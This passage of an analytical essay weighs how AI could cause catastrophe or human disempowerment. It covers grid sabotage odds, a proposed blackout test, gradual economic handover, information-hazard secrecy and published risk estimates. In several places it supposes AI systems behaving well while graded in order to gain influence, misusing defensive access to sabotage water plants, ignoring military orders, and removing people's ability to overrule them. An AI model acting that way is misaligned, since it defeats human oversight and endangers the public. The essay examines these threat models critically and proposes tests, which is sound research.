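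If an attack has to succeed in many places, even modest improvements in defense can greatly reduce its chance of success. Suppose a worldwide blackout requires an AI to disable ten separate systems, and it has a 90 percent chance of disabling each one. Its chance of disabling all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. If better defenses lower the chance for each system to 70 percent, the chance for all ten drops to 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 percent. But this assumes that the systems are independent. If all ten share one flaw, an attacker who finds it might disable them together, and the chance could stay close to 70 percent.

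Infrastructure is one of the areas where defenders are slowest to fix flaws. A software company can often fix one within days, but a water plant may have to wait for the manufacturer to certify the fix and then shut down to install it. Sometimes no fix exists. The hackers in the July attacks mostly targeted poorly protected devices on the open internet, which operators could have disconnected without any help from AI.

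*Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help* (Teale, 2026) reported that more than 100 water systems had contacted the Water Watch Center since it opened in August. At that rate it would take centuries to hear from every water system, although the center plans to work through security companies that each serve many utilities. Attackers are also limited for now. AISI and its American counterpart found in 2026 that the Chinese model Kimi K3 was worse at hacking than the leading closed American models, which gives defenders some time before the strongest abilities spread.

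The defensive tools could make sabotage easier for a misaligned AI. An agent that protects a water plant in real time needs access to its controls. If the agent is trustworthy, the plant is safer from everyone else, but a misaligned agent could use that access to sabotage the plant without having to break in.

### A blackout exercise

A fair test would have an AI attack a power grid while a repair crew tries to restore it. In 2018 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran an exercise on Plum Island, New York, in which crews had to restart an isolated grid while hackers attacked it. A similar exercise with an AI as the attacker could test the claim that outages can last.

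| | A claim about lasting outages |
|---|---|
| Actor | An AI agent, with no human help once the exercise begins |
| Means | Weaknesses in equipment that utilities already use |
| Step | The AI cuts the power on an isolated test grid and stops a crew from restoring it |
| Threshold | The power stays off for seven days in at least five of ten exercises |
| Date | The end of 2028 |
| Refuting result | The crew restores power within seven days in at least six of the ten exercises, using the best AI available at that date |

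Seven days is longer than any power, water or fuel outage that hackers caused in the cases above. Since nobody wants the AI to do real damage, referees would have to rule on what damage its attacks would have done, and both sides should agree beforehand on how long each repair would take. If the AI lost, it would be hard to argue that AI of that generation could keep whole countries without power. If it won, a proponent would still have to explain how it could do the same to thousands of grids at once.

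The organizers could also repeat the exercise with half the crew absent, as might happen during a pandemic. If the remaining crew still restored the power in time, that would count against the claim that sabotage and disease together are much worse than either alone.

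## Testing the economic-control route

An AI could gain economic control without attacking anyone, by legally earning money, signing contracts through a company, and making decisions that people ask it to make. This route leads first to disempowerment, so people might be alive, comfortable and richer than before when they lose control of their future.

People have lost some control of their property through ordinary business before. In 1932 Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means described a separation of ownership and control in large American companies, as Cheffins recounts in *The Rise and Fall (?) of the Berle-Means Corporation*. Scattered shareholders owned these companies, but managers ran them. Shareholders have since won back some power, partly because large investment funds gained enough shares to pressure managers. Many shareholders also did well while they had little say, so a loss of control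 is not a disaster in itself.

So ownership, contracts and delegation already exist, but the economic-control route also depends on an AI that can replace people in nearly every job, and no such AI exists.

### How people could lose control without a fight

The best-known version of the story is Paul Christiano's 2019 post *What failure looks like*. Christiano thought a sudden takeover by a malicious AI was probably the wrong picture. He observed that trial and error works well for goals people can measure and badly for goals they can't. It is easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, and easier to increase someone's wealth on paper than their control over resources. AI would widen this gap because it can try far more strategies than people can.

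At first, people notice when a measure stops tracking what they care about, and they fix the measure. As the economy gets more complicated, they need AI to do the checking, and they train that AI on something measurable too. Police systems then learn to suppress complaints, and AI advisers persuade investors that their money has changed the world when it hasn't. Eventually, what people want has little effect on what happens.

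*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts by asking why institutions serve people at all. Voting and consumer choice are part of the answer, but institutions also need people to do the work. A government that treats its citizens badly enough risks strikes, desertion and lost taxes. People rarely think about this protection because they have never been without it. If AI does the work, governments and companies need people less, and people have less power to correct them. The problem can also spread to politics, since companies that no longer need workers can still pay for lobbying and influence what voters read.

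Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that depend on oil revenue. A government funded by oil needs little from its citizens and has less reason to listen to them. The comparison is suggestive, but Norway earns a great deal from oil and is one of the most democratic countries in the world. It was already a democracy when it found the oil, as many countries will be if AI takes over the work. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians to do the work outside the oil industry.

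Some made-up numbers show how people could lose influence while getting richer. Suppose people earn $100 for every $1 that AI-run businesses earn. People's income grows by 2 percent a year, and the businesses' income grows by 50 percent. After 20 years:

People: 100 × 1.02²⁰ ≈ $149

AI-run businesses: 1 × 1.5²⁰ ≈ $3,325

People are about 50 percent richer, but their share of the total has fallen from 99 percent to about 4 percent. If they own the businesses and can direct the profits, they may have lost nothing. The argument therefore holds only if ownership becomes a formality, as it partly did for the shareholders Berle and Means studied.

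### Why would anyone die?

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people live well but have little influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to get what they need to live. In the example, $149 buys a comfortable life unless AI-run businesses bid up the price of land, energy and water. So to argue that powerlessness leads to death, a proponent must add that the AI economy will use up what people need to survive and that nobody will be able to set enough of it aside for them. For extinction, this has to happen everywhere, including to people who grow their own food and buy very little.

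Horses are the usual comparison. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960, after cars and tractors took over their work. Horses had no property or vote, but they didn't die out, because people like having them around. It is hard to say whether anything in an AI economy would feel that way about people.

Military force could supply the missing premise. In a comment on *What failure looks like*, Carl Shulman, a longtime writer on AI risk, complained that Christiano's phrasing misled readers into thinking the story had no robot armies. Shulman argued that any army worth having by then would be robotic, so AI systems could seize everything and people couldn't fight back even if they were united. This makes extinction much easier to explain, but the economic-control route then requires an attack after all, using armies that nobody has built.

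### Seizing wealth and being handed it

An AI that seizes wealth acts on a plan, which might involve hiding money from its owners or setting up companies in other people's names, as the copies in Karnofsky's argument could. But a society could hand over its decisions to AI without anyone, including the AI, planning it.

Christiano's post covers both possibilities. The second half is about systems that seek influence. Training might favor them by accident, because performing well while people are grading them would help them gain influence. Such systems would be useful and look harmless until people could no longer recover if many of them failed together. That point would probably first come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. There might also be no visible disaster, and military leaders might give an order one day and find that their automated forces ignored it. Christiano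 said he didn't know how often training would produce systems like this.

Investigators could look for seizure directly by tracing money that no person seems to control or searching for agents still running after their owners closed the account. Researchers could also give an agent a real budget, let it run a business for six months, and then tell it to close the business and return the money. If agents consistently returned all the money in tests they couldn't distinguish from ordinary work, seizure would look less likely.

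Those results would hardly matter to someone worried about a handover, because honest agents could still leave people unable to manage without them. The two dangers can also overlap. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that even a single AI trying to promote human welfare might find it rational to take away people's ability to overrule it. This could happen without competition between AIs, and an audit for stolen money wouldn't detect it.

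### Agents with spending power

Since September 2026, large numbers of people have been able to give an AI access to their money. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. Dots were previously available only on a $100 plan, but on December 2 OpenAI opened them to subscribers who pay $20 a month (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*).

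Meta's agent, Muse, is probably used more for shopping. According to Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set it up within a month and a half. About 25 percent of them use it on a given day. More than a quarter of users shop with it, and their average purchase is over $200. The payments company Stripe had to raise credit limits in the first week.

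These numbers are impressive for a new product but tiny compared with a whole economy. If 2.5 million people each made one $200 purchase, they would spend $500 million. Americans alone spend roughly $2.5 trillion in a month and a half, about 5,000 times as much.

The figures measure how willing people are to let an agent shop for them, but they don't show who made the decision. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) describes an OpenAI demonstration in which a Dot notices that its user is working through dinner and suggests two deliveries. The user chooses one, and the Dot waits for approval before ordering, so the user still decides what to buy. Users can also block particular actions and watch what a Dot is doing, and they have to change their own passwords.

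One of the measures Kulveit and colleagues propose, spending by AI without human supervision, would be more informative than Meta's figures, which don't separate purchases a person approved from purchases nobody checked. Cost may also keep agents from spreading for a while, since both companies say these agents take a lot of computing power, but that cost is falling. OpenAI says one of its newer models costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on the harder everyday tasks.

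Meta plans to charge businesses a fee on transactions that Muse helps with. Meta would then earn more when people buy more, which makes Muse a fairly good example of Christiano's worry about measurable goals. But if Muse starts steering people toward expensive shoes, the most likely explanation is that Meta has gained some control over its users, and a regulator would know to contact Meta.

Experiments in which a model runs a business test whether an AI can manage one. Even large profits would show only that, since the owners could close the business whenever they liked. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, gave discounts to people who asked, and told a customer that it would deliver products in person while wearing a blazer. The shop lost money. Newer models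 mostly made a profit later that year, although one came close to agreeing to buy onions at a price fixed in advance, a kind of contract that US law has banned since 1958. Models have improved a lot since then.

### Who does the work

About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures that *Fortune* reported in December 2026. Adoption is a poor measure of dependence, because a bakery that writes its advertisements with a chatbot counts as much as a bank that lets AI approve loans. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, only 37 percent of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before, and the rest could probably get by without it.

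Employment figures are closer to what Kulveit and colleagues have in mind. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US reported that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if its pre-pandemic trend had continued, mostly because companies hired fewer people. They named AI as a possible cause. Even if AI caused the whole shortfall, the people without those jobs can still vote, and the figure doesn't show whether AI or a human manager now makes the decisions. Wages as a share of American national income are another obvious measure, but they were gradually falling long before chatbots could do people's jobs.

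AI companies have gone further than anyone else in handing work to AI. Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the code the company added in September 2026. It also estimated, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26 percent of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents finished, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. These figures measure how much work AI does, but people at both companies still supervise that work and can reject it.

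But people may not be able to examine the code closely. Anthropic's engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. If carefully reviewing an engineer's daily code took half an hour in 2024, it would now take more than 22 hours. Either people check less thoroughly or they have AI do some of the checking, which is the step in Christiano's story where people start to lose track. This is better evidence for the economic-control route than grocery orders are, though a company could still slow down if it decided it no longer understood its software.

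### Can people take control back?

One objection is that people can withdraw any access they give. A Dot's owner can disconnect it, a board can remove its AI manager, and a court can freeze a bank account. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that delegation alone isn't disempowerment, because people may still have the right to decide, a replacement for the AI, and institutions able to change the arrangement. Users of Dots and Muse have all three today.

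Some legal scholars would go much further. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes AI-run corporations called A-corps. It acknowledges that if A-corps succeed, AIs could control a large part of the economy. It replies that governments can tax A-corps and redistribute the money, and that humans will still vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) replies in effect that people could keep their votes but lose the ability to use them well. Each time an institution bypasses human judgement, people get less practice at judging, until they no longer know enough to challenge a decision. Something similar has happened to pilots. In 2013 the US aviation regulator warned that relying on autopilot could erode their flying skills, and encouraged airlines to let them fly by hand more often. The problem is real, but in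 aviation people noticed it and had a remedy. That remedy, regular practice, would be harder to keep up in a job that AI does a thousand times faster.

Christiano gave a stronger reply on the podcast AXRP (2021). He imagined a world that has delegated its work to 100 billion AI employees. That world has no other workforce to go back to, the AI system could clearly stop anyone who tried to reverse the change, and nearly all activity is carried out by AIs that would oppose reversing it. He may well be right about that world. But whether people can still take back control before it arrives depends on how much they would have to give up to do so, which is very little right now.

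Another common objection is that competition would keep AI-run companies in check, since customers can leave one that behaves badly for another. This is a decent argument against a single AI seizing everything, although a commenter on Christiano's post suggested that AIs might merge much more easily than human organizations do, because copies of one system don't have to negotiate with each other. But competition doesn't prevent a handover of control, and may encourage one. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes companies that replace human managers with AI because refusing would put them at an economic disadvantage. Each replacement makes sense for the company making it, so control passes to AIs without anyone deciding to give it up.

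The mechanization of farming is somewhat reassuring. Around 1800 most American workers farmed, and fewer than 2 in 100 do now. Machines took over the work, but people found other jobs and the machines didn't gain control of the economy. Proponents reply that people moved into jobs that required thinking, which those machines couldn't do but AI can. That is a sensible reason to doubt the precedent, though it would be stronger if AI could already do most of those jobs.

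The philosopher Petr Jedlička is probably the most thorough critic of the gradual story. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process. They treat people as onlookers, although English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. The workers AI threatens are often highly skilled, so they may organize better than the Luddites did. Jedlička also doubts that AI will spread the same way in the United States, the European Union and China, because their laws and institutions are so different.

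This is a serious gap in the gradual story, and the strikes are good evidence that people will resist. But the Hollywood strike worked because the studios needed writers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that protection to disappear. The Luddites faced an army and lost. To stop a handover, resistance will probably have to come while people's work is still needed, and Jedlička's examples don't show that it would come in time.

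### Can a slow story fail?

Christiano wrote that there "may not be any discrete point" at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Lobbyists and corrupt officials already steer institutions away from what the public wants, so it would be hard to tell how much AI was adding. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that humanity has no central authority and no explicit goals. It defines control as people's collective ability to set and reset the goals that shape their future, which is reasonable but hard to measure.

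The slow story is also compatible with good news. A scandal caused by an AI system would fit the story, which includes failures, but so would good behavior, because in the story systems gain influence by being useful. Christiano even suggested that fixing small failures promptly might deprive people of the medium-sized ones that would have warned them.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one person thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AI will suddenly seize power, and would expect it to happen within ten years with 50 percent probability if that theory is right. Another person gives the slow story a 20 percent chance, and would expect ten calm years with 90 percent probability if it is right. Both would expect ten calm years with 95 percent probability if their theory is wrong. After ten calm years:

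Sudden: (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 12 percent

Slow: (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 19 percent

The same ten calm years should lower our confidence in the sudden theory a good deal and in the slow theory hardly at all, because a slow process would look calm for a long time. Believers in the slow theory can fairly point this out, but they should get little credit when it survives evidence that could hardly have counted against it.

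The slow story does have an advantage, though, because it describes many years of change before the end, and people can measure that change. Besides unsupervised spending, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of corporate decisions that AI makes. If AI kept getting much better, these trends would count against a handover:

- People's share of total income holds steady, counting wages and profits from property they can actually direct.
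- Agents' spending without anyone's approval stays a small part of all spending.
- Companies and public agencies that switch off their AI for a week find it no harder each year.
- Courts and regulators keep overturning profitable decisions made by AI, and the companies comply.
- Countries that restrict AI don't fall behind the ones that don't.

If wages hold up because AI turns out to be bad at most jobs, the theory hasn't been tested yet, because its prediction is conditional on AI getting better. The opposite trends wouldn't show that anyone was going to die either, since that conclusion needs the extra premise about food, land or force.

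A proponent could turn the first trend into a testable prediction. For example, they could predict that within ten years of AI being able to do most desk jobs more cheaply than people, wages will fall below a third of American national income, and people won't make up the difference from profits they control. The threshold is only illustrative. If wages are still above half after ten years, the proponent can extend the deadline, but should become less confident each time.

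## Judging a scenario whose details cannot be published

Critics such as Andrew Ng, who found the scenarios he heard too vague, want enough detail to check whether each step would work. A plan for a plague that is detailed enough for an expert to check may also be detailed enough for somebody to follow, so publishing it could help someone do harm in a way that publishing a prediction about wages would not.

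Replacing nanotechnology with existing means makes this problem worse. Yudkowsky could have described his molecular machines in much more detail with little danger, because nobody can build them. A plan that used known viruses and ordinary laboratory equipment might work today. Such a plan is easier to test in principle, but it is harder to test in public because publishing the details could help someone carry it out.

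### What makes information hazardous

Nick Bostrom named the problem in *Information Hazards* (2011), defining an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". Instructions for a weapon that wouldn't work don't meet this definition, because they aren't true. Anyone who calls a scenario too hazardous to publish in this sense is therefore also claiming that it is correct, which is what the critic doubts.

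Both specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, and general ideas can be hazardous. Bostrom added that drawing attention to something already public can increase the risk, because someone who wants to do harm has many options and doesn't know which are worth pursuing. This seems to have happened at least once. In *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions* (2024), Chris Bakerlee and Tessa Alexanian cite a 1999 email by Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda. He wrote that the group had noticed biological weapons only after its enemies repeatedly said they worried about how easy the weapons were to make.

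Bakerlee and Alexanian also tried to estimate what publication might cost. Suppose one weapon design accounts for 5 percent of the risk of a biological catastrophe over the next 30 years, and everyone will learn of it in 10 years anyway. Publishing it now means 30 years of exposure instead of 20, so the risk from that design rises by half. If the total risk was 10 percent, it becomes:

10% + (10% × 0.05 × 0.5) = 10.25 percent

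(They put the increase at 2.5 percentage points, which would be right only if a catastrophe were otherwise certain.) An increase of a quarter of a percentage point is still a very large risk to take to win an argument.

The most dangerous detail is often the one a skeptic most wants to see. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) point out in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that a dangerous project may need several pieces of knowledge, and that the hardest piece to discover helps an attacker most. That piece is also the one a skeptic is most likely to think nobody can supply.

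### Nielsen's case for staying vague

The scientist Michael Nielsen took this reasoning further in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023). He argued that the most direct way to make a strong case for extinction risk is to describe a concrete path to extinction in convincing detail, and that any progress on that description makes extinction more likely. Working instructions for a cheap antimatter bomb would be far more persuasive than a remark that a superintelligence might invent one, but nobody should publish them. Nielsen had heard an AI investor complain that "the doomers never describe in convincing detail how things will go bad". He understood the frustration, but thought the vagueness was "something to celebrate and preserve".

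That explains well why a sound argument might look vague. But an unsound one would look vague too, and Nielsen himself says the obstacle would exist even if the whole worry were "total baloney". Vagueness therefore neither proves that proponents have no argument nor counts in their favor.

Nielsen described two more obstacles. A strong enough argument would probably lead people to prevent the catastrophe, so the prediction would never come true. And if a person can describe a path to extinction in detail, finding that path didn't take superhuman intelligence.

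Carrying out the scenario might still require a superintelligence, though, which weakens the case for secrecy. Suppose a scenario needs a hundred thousand copies of an AI, each breaking into a different power company. A terrorist who read about it would still not have the copies. (The AI might read about it too, but an AI much smarter than people presumably wouldn't need the help.) Lewis and colleagues make a similar point about human attackers, since the same information can be dangerous if a rogue state has it but useless to a lone terrorist. So a proponent who won't describe a scenario that only a superintelligence could carry out should say which part of it would help somebody who exists now.

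Nielsen doesn't think critics are wrong to ask for details. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), he notes that Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein explained to President Roosevelt which materials would split and how this would lead to an explosion, rather than just offering an intuition about atomic bombs. They did this privately, so a proponent can share details without publishing them. Telling a government also has risks. Bakerlee and Alexanian think the researchers who raised the alarm about nuclear weapons may have sped up the arms race.

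### How secrecy protects a weak argument

Thorstad, who criticized Ord's estimate of the risk from engineered pandemics, has described asking senior people in effective altruism, some of whom worked on biosecurity, what exactly the risk was supposed to be. They told him the details were an information hazard. He suggested they take their concerns to a government health agency, or even the CIA, for an independent assessment, and they refused that too. One said they understood why he couldn't believe them on those terms.

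Withholding a scenario's details from a critic with a blog is reasonable, but withholding them from every government is much harder to defend, because officials can't prepare for a threat they have never heard of.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued against this kind of secrecy in *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* (2023). Claiming to have a dangerous idea makes a person look clever and responsible, and if nobody else sees the idea, nobody can show that it is wrong. "It is impossible to short an infohazard", Millidge wrote, meaning that nobody can bet against one. People had often told Millidge about ideas that were supposedly too dangerous to share, and some of these turned out to have been in the published literature for years, with very mixed results.

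Beren would accept a claim of secrecy only with strong evidence of four things: the idea substantially advances AI capabilities, it works on real systems at scale, the field doesn't already know it, and it has no use for safety. This standard was for ideas about building AI, and it doesn't transfer neatly to catastrophes. Nobody should test a plague at scale to prove that it deserves secrecy. And nearly all knowledge about dangerous diseases has some use in defending against them, so the last condition would allow almost anything to be published. A version for catastrophe scenarios might instead require that:

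- the detail would let somebody do considerably more harm than public information already does
- a qualified person other than the claimant thinks it would work
- it isn't already easy to find
- publishing it would help attackers more than defenders

Lewis and colleagues place the burden of proof differently, saying that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution because underestimating the danger does more damage than overestimating it. That seems right for deciding whether to publish a scenario, but it doesn't settle whether to believe it, since someone can be right to withhold a scenario without having given others any reason to accept it.

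Withholding details can preserve a mistake. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin and said existing antitoxins could not neutralize it. A journal let them publish without the genetic sequence. When other laboratories received samples and tested them, they found that existing antitoxin could neutralize the toxin and that it was less novel than reported. Had the danger been real, the secrecy would also have slowed work on a treatment.

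In *Against Doom & Pause AI*, the blogger SE Gyges quotes Beren's standard and complains that people who think doom is inevitable have no specific criteria for abandoning the idea. Secret scenarios could make that worse, because a proponent whose published scenarios had all failed could say that the good ones were secret.

### Ways to check a withheld claim

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) held that saying confidently whether AI increases biological risk requires a sound account of how it would do so and a robust way to test that account. It found that the studies available then were often speculative or not very transparent. Researchers have run better studies since, but some details will always have to stay private. Proponents have several ways to let people check a claim without publishing everything.

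| Method | What an outsider can check | What the outsider must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the requirements but not the methods | Whether the requirements fit together and would cause the claimed harm | That anything could meet them |
| Test a harmless stand-in | The procedure and the results | That the real task is about as hard |
| Show the details to cleared experts | Who the experts are and what they concluded | Their judgement, and that they saw everything relevant |
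| Have a third party evaluate the claim and redact the report | The methods and results left in the report | That the missing parts wouldn't change the conclusion |
| Commit to a threshold in advance | Whether the result crossed it, and whether anyone moved it | That the test measures the right thing and someone scored it honestly |

For discussions of disease, Bakerlee and Alexanian recommend using either historical examples or a "black box", meaning an imaginary germ described only by what it does. RAND's team took much the same approach when it supposed that an AI had nearly 100 percent lethal pathogens and asked who would survive. Anyone can check that arithmetic, but it can't show that such pathogens are possible, which many skeptics would dispute first.

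Stand-ins are better evidence because somebody has to carry out the task. The 2025 laboratory trial with novices, for example, used a kind of virus that doesn't cause disease. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* advises people to take as few steps as possible toward a real hazard and to leave anything further to professionals working under security classification. Whoever designs a stand-in should say whether it is easier or harder than the real task. If an AI fails at an easier task, that supports the skeptic, but failure at a harder one is little evidence about whether it could do the real task.

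Review by cleared experts can go badly wrong when the experts share an assumption. In 2003 the US government told the United Nations that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons, but inspectors never found any. The claim rested largely on a single informant, who later admitted lying, and the public couldn't examine the intelligence behind it.

How much a panel's approval is worth depends on how often it would approve a bad scenario. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a reader thinks a secret scenario has a 30 percent chance of being sound. The panel would endorse a sound scenario 90 percent of the time and an unsound one 20 percent of the time. If the panel endorses it, the chance that it is sound rises to:

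(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 66 percent

If the panel would also endorse 80 percent of unsound scenarios, the figure is only about 33 percent, and the reader learns almost nothing from the review. So a panel should publish how many scenarios it has rejected, which it can do without describing any of them.

Redacted reports raise a similar problem. Anthropic removed text from its public risk report on Claude Mythos Preview either because it might help someone misuse AI or because it was commercially sensitive. Anthropic gave the full version to an internal team, planned to give it to some outside reviewers, and said it would ask both groups whether the redactions were appropriate. That is a good practice, especially if the reviewers can publish their objections. But protecting trade secrets is a much weaker excuse for hiding evidence about a catastrophe than preventing misuse, so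 readers should want to know the reason for each redaction.

Publishing a threshold best answers the unfalsifiability charge, because the result that would refute a scenario is usually harmless to publish even when the scenario isn't. A proponent could keep the details of a plague scenario secret and still announce that it depends on an AI being able to run a harmless laboratory project without human direction by 2030. If no AI can do so by then, the scenario is refuted.

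### Two results that companies withheld

In October 2025 Microsoft researchers published a paper in *Science* about a weakness in the software that DNA companies use to screen orders. They had kept the project confidential while they and their partners developed and distributed a fix. According to MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2025), *Science* rejected their first submission because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the work. Critics make the same complaint about AI scenarios, and the researchers had to find an answer to it.

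Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the arrangement *Science* accepted. The researchers sorted their data and code into tiers by hazard, and a nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, controls access. Scientists who want the withheld material must say who they are and what they will use it for. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign agreements with non-disclosure terms. The arrangement also allows material to be declassified once the risk subsides.

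So a skeptical scientist can try to reproduce the result, which is far more than Thorstad could do. Everyone else has to trust that the committee doesn't turn away qualified critics and that the non-disclosure terms would let a critic say publicly that the work was wrong.

The other case is Claude Mythos Preview. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that the model's hacking skills made it too dangerous to release publicly. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) quoted the head of the company's red team, Logan Graham, as saying the model could find "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities". Anthropic gave about 50 organizations access, which Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) called, in many respects, the responsible disclosure that security researchers had long urged. But according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark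 for AI capability*, more than 99 percent of the flaws were still unpatched at the announcement, so Anthropic couldn't safely describe them.

Anthropic published cryptographic commitments instead. These use a hash function, a calculation that turns a text of any length into a short string of characters. The same text always produces the same string, but changing even one comma produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find a second text that matches. Anthropic keeps a public ledger with a hash for each finding, and adds more detail as the finding moves through disclosure. Once the full text is public, anyone can hash it and compare the result with the ledger to confirm that Anthropic didn't rewrite it.

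A hash doesn't show that a flaw is real. The ledger's dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the date Anthropic computed or listed the hash, but outsiders can save copies of the page to keep their own record of when each hash appeared. They should also count the findings that Anthropic never reveals, because anyone can seem good at prediction by sealing a hundred predictions and opening only the correct ones.

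In May, Anthropic let companies share more of what they had found, which provided some outside evidence. Gizmodo's *Anthropic is loosening the secrecy around Claude Mythos* quotes Cloudflare's security chief, Grant Bourzikas, who thought Mythos Preview was similar to other bug-finding models except that it could combine several minor flaws into one serious attack. His account supports part of Anthropic's claim, in less dramatic language.

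Sealed claims suit software because its flaws usually get patched, and then the details are safe to publish. Weaknesses in the human body are often vastly harder to fix, as Bakerlee and Alexanian note, so a plan for a plague might have to stay sealed forever. A proponent could still publish a hash of the plan and show the text to cleared reviewers, who would confirm that the two matched. This would at least prevent anyone from quietly replacing a failed scenario with a better one.

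### A checklist for a redacted claim

1. Does the public part state who acts, what harm results, and by when?
2. Which step is missing, and could anyone alive today use it?
3. Is the reason for withholding it danger, or commercial interest?
4. Has a qualified person who doubted the claim seen the full version?
5. Could that person say publicly that it was wrong?
6. Has anyone tested a harmless version of the hardest step?
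7. Did the claimant say beforehand what result would count against the claim?
8. When, if ever, will the missing part become public?

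## What existing means do to claims of inevitability

A scenario that passed every item on that checklist would show that an AI could cause a catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares claim much more. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes their book as saying that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything remotely like current techniques, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". Plagues and sabotage are good evidence that an AI could cause a catastrophe, but it is much less clear that they support the claim that everyone will die.

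### Could, probably would, almost certainly would

People who argue about AI and extinction often confuse three claims. "AI could kill everyone" is true even if the chance is one in a thousand. "AI probably would" means the chance is above 50 percent. The inevitability claim is that AI almost certainly would, which here means a chance of at least 95 percent.

Hardly anybody denies that AI could cause a catastrophe. In a skeptical 2023 essay for the magazine *Noema*, four AI researchers, including Richards and Agüera y Arcas, called extinction by a rogue superintelligence "extremely unlikely" but "not an impossibility".

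The best-known estimates from people who are worried cover different outcomes and periods. The highest is in MIRI's *The Problem*, a summary of the organization's case. Evan Hubinger gave his in the post that backed Coxon's, which Maxwell (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, responded to it on the BBC's *Newsnight*, in an interview that 凤凰网科技's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026) covered in Chinese. A month later he gave *The Guardian* a wider range, according to 字母榜's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), also in Chinese. Paul Christiano spoke twice in November, first at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, which Wells (2026) described in *Driverless*, and then in a podcast interview, Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026).

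| Who | Where | Outcome | Time span and conditions | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's research leadership | *The Problem* | Extinction | No date, but assumes no aggressive policy response soon | Upward of 90% |
| Hubinger | Post on X, September 2026 | Death of all humans | The next decade | More than 10% |
| Hinton | *Newsnight*, September 9, 2026 | Death of all humans | The next decade | 10% is not unreasonable |
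| Hinton | *Guardian* interview, October 2026 | Extinction | The coming decades | 10–20% |
| Christiano | First Hinton Lecture, November 9, 2026 | AI takeover | Three years, if development continues as fast as possible | "Something like a coin flip" |
| Christiano | Dwarkesh Podcast, November 16, 2026 | AI takeover | The next year | More like 10% than 1% |

Only MIRI's estimate is close to the inevitability claim. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky gave a higher figure when he told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5 percent chance of being killed by AI. Hubinger's and Hinton's figures are frightening, but a 10 or 20 percent chance of extinction means humanity will probably survive.

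Fewer well-known people defend the claim that AI probably would kill everyone. Kokotajlo said in 2024 that there was a 70 percent chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity. Christiano's estimate of about 50 percent is close to "probably", but it was for takeover, which he defined as AI systems being in control while anyone who wanted to stop them was as helpless as one person against the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, which is a weaker claim than that everyone would.

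The table can also hide how confident people are that superintelligence would kill everyone. The book's claim assumes that somebody builds superintelligence, whereas Hubinger's ten-year estimate has to allow for the possibility that nobody does in that time. Someone who thinks there is a 20 percent chance of superintelligence within a decade, and is 95 percent sure that it would kill everyone, should put the ten-year risk at 19 percent and would look moderate in the table.

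Christiano said enough to separate the two. He gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. If a takeover could happen only through superintelligence, then:

0.10 / 0.33 ≈ 30 percent

This is rough, because the 10 percent figure allows for some slowing down and the one-in-three figure does not. He put the risk of going at full speed at "significantly more" than 10 percent, so his answer to the book's question is probably well above 30 percent.

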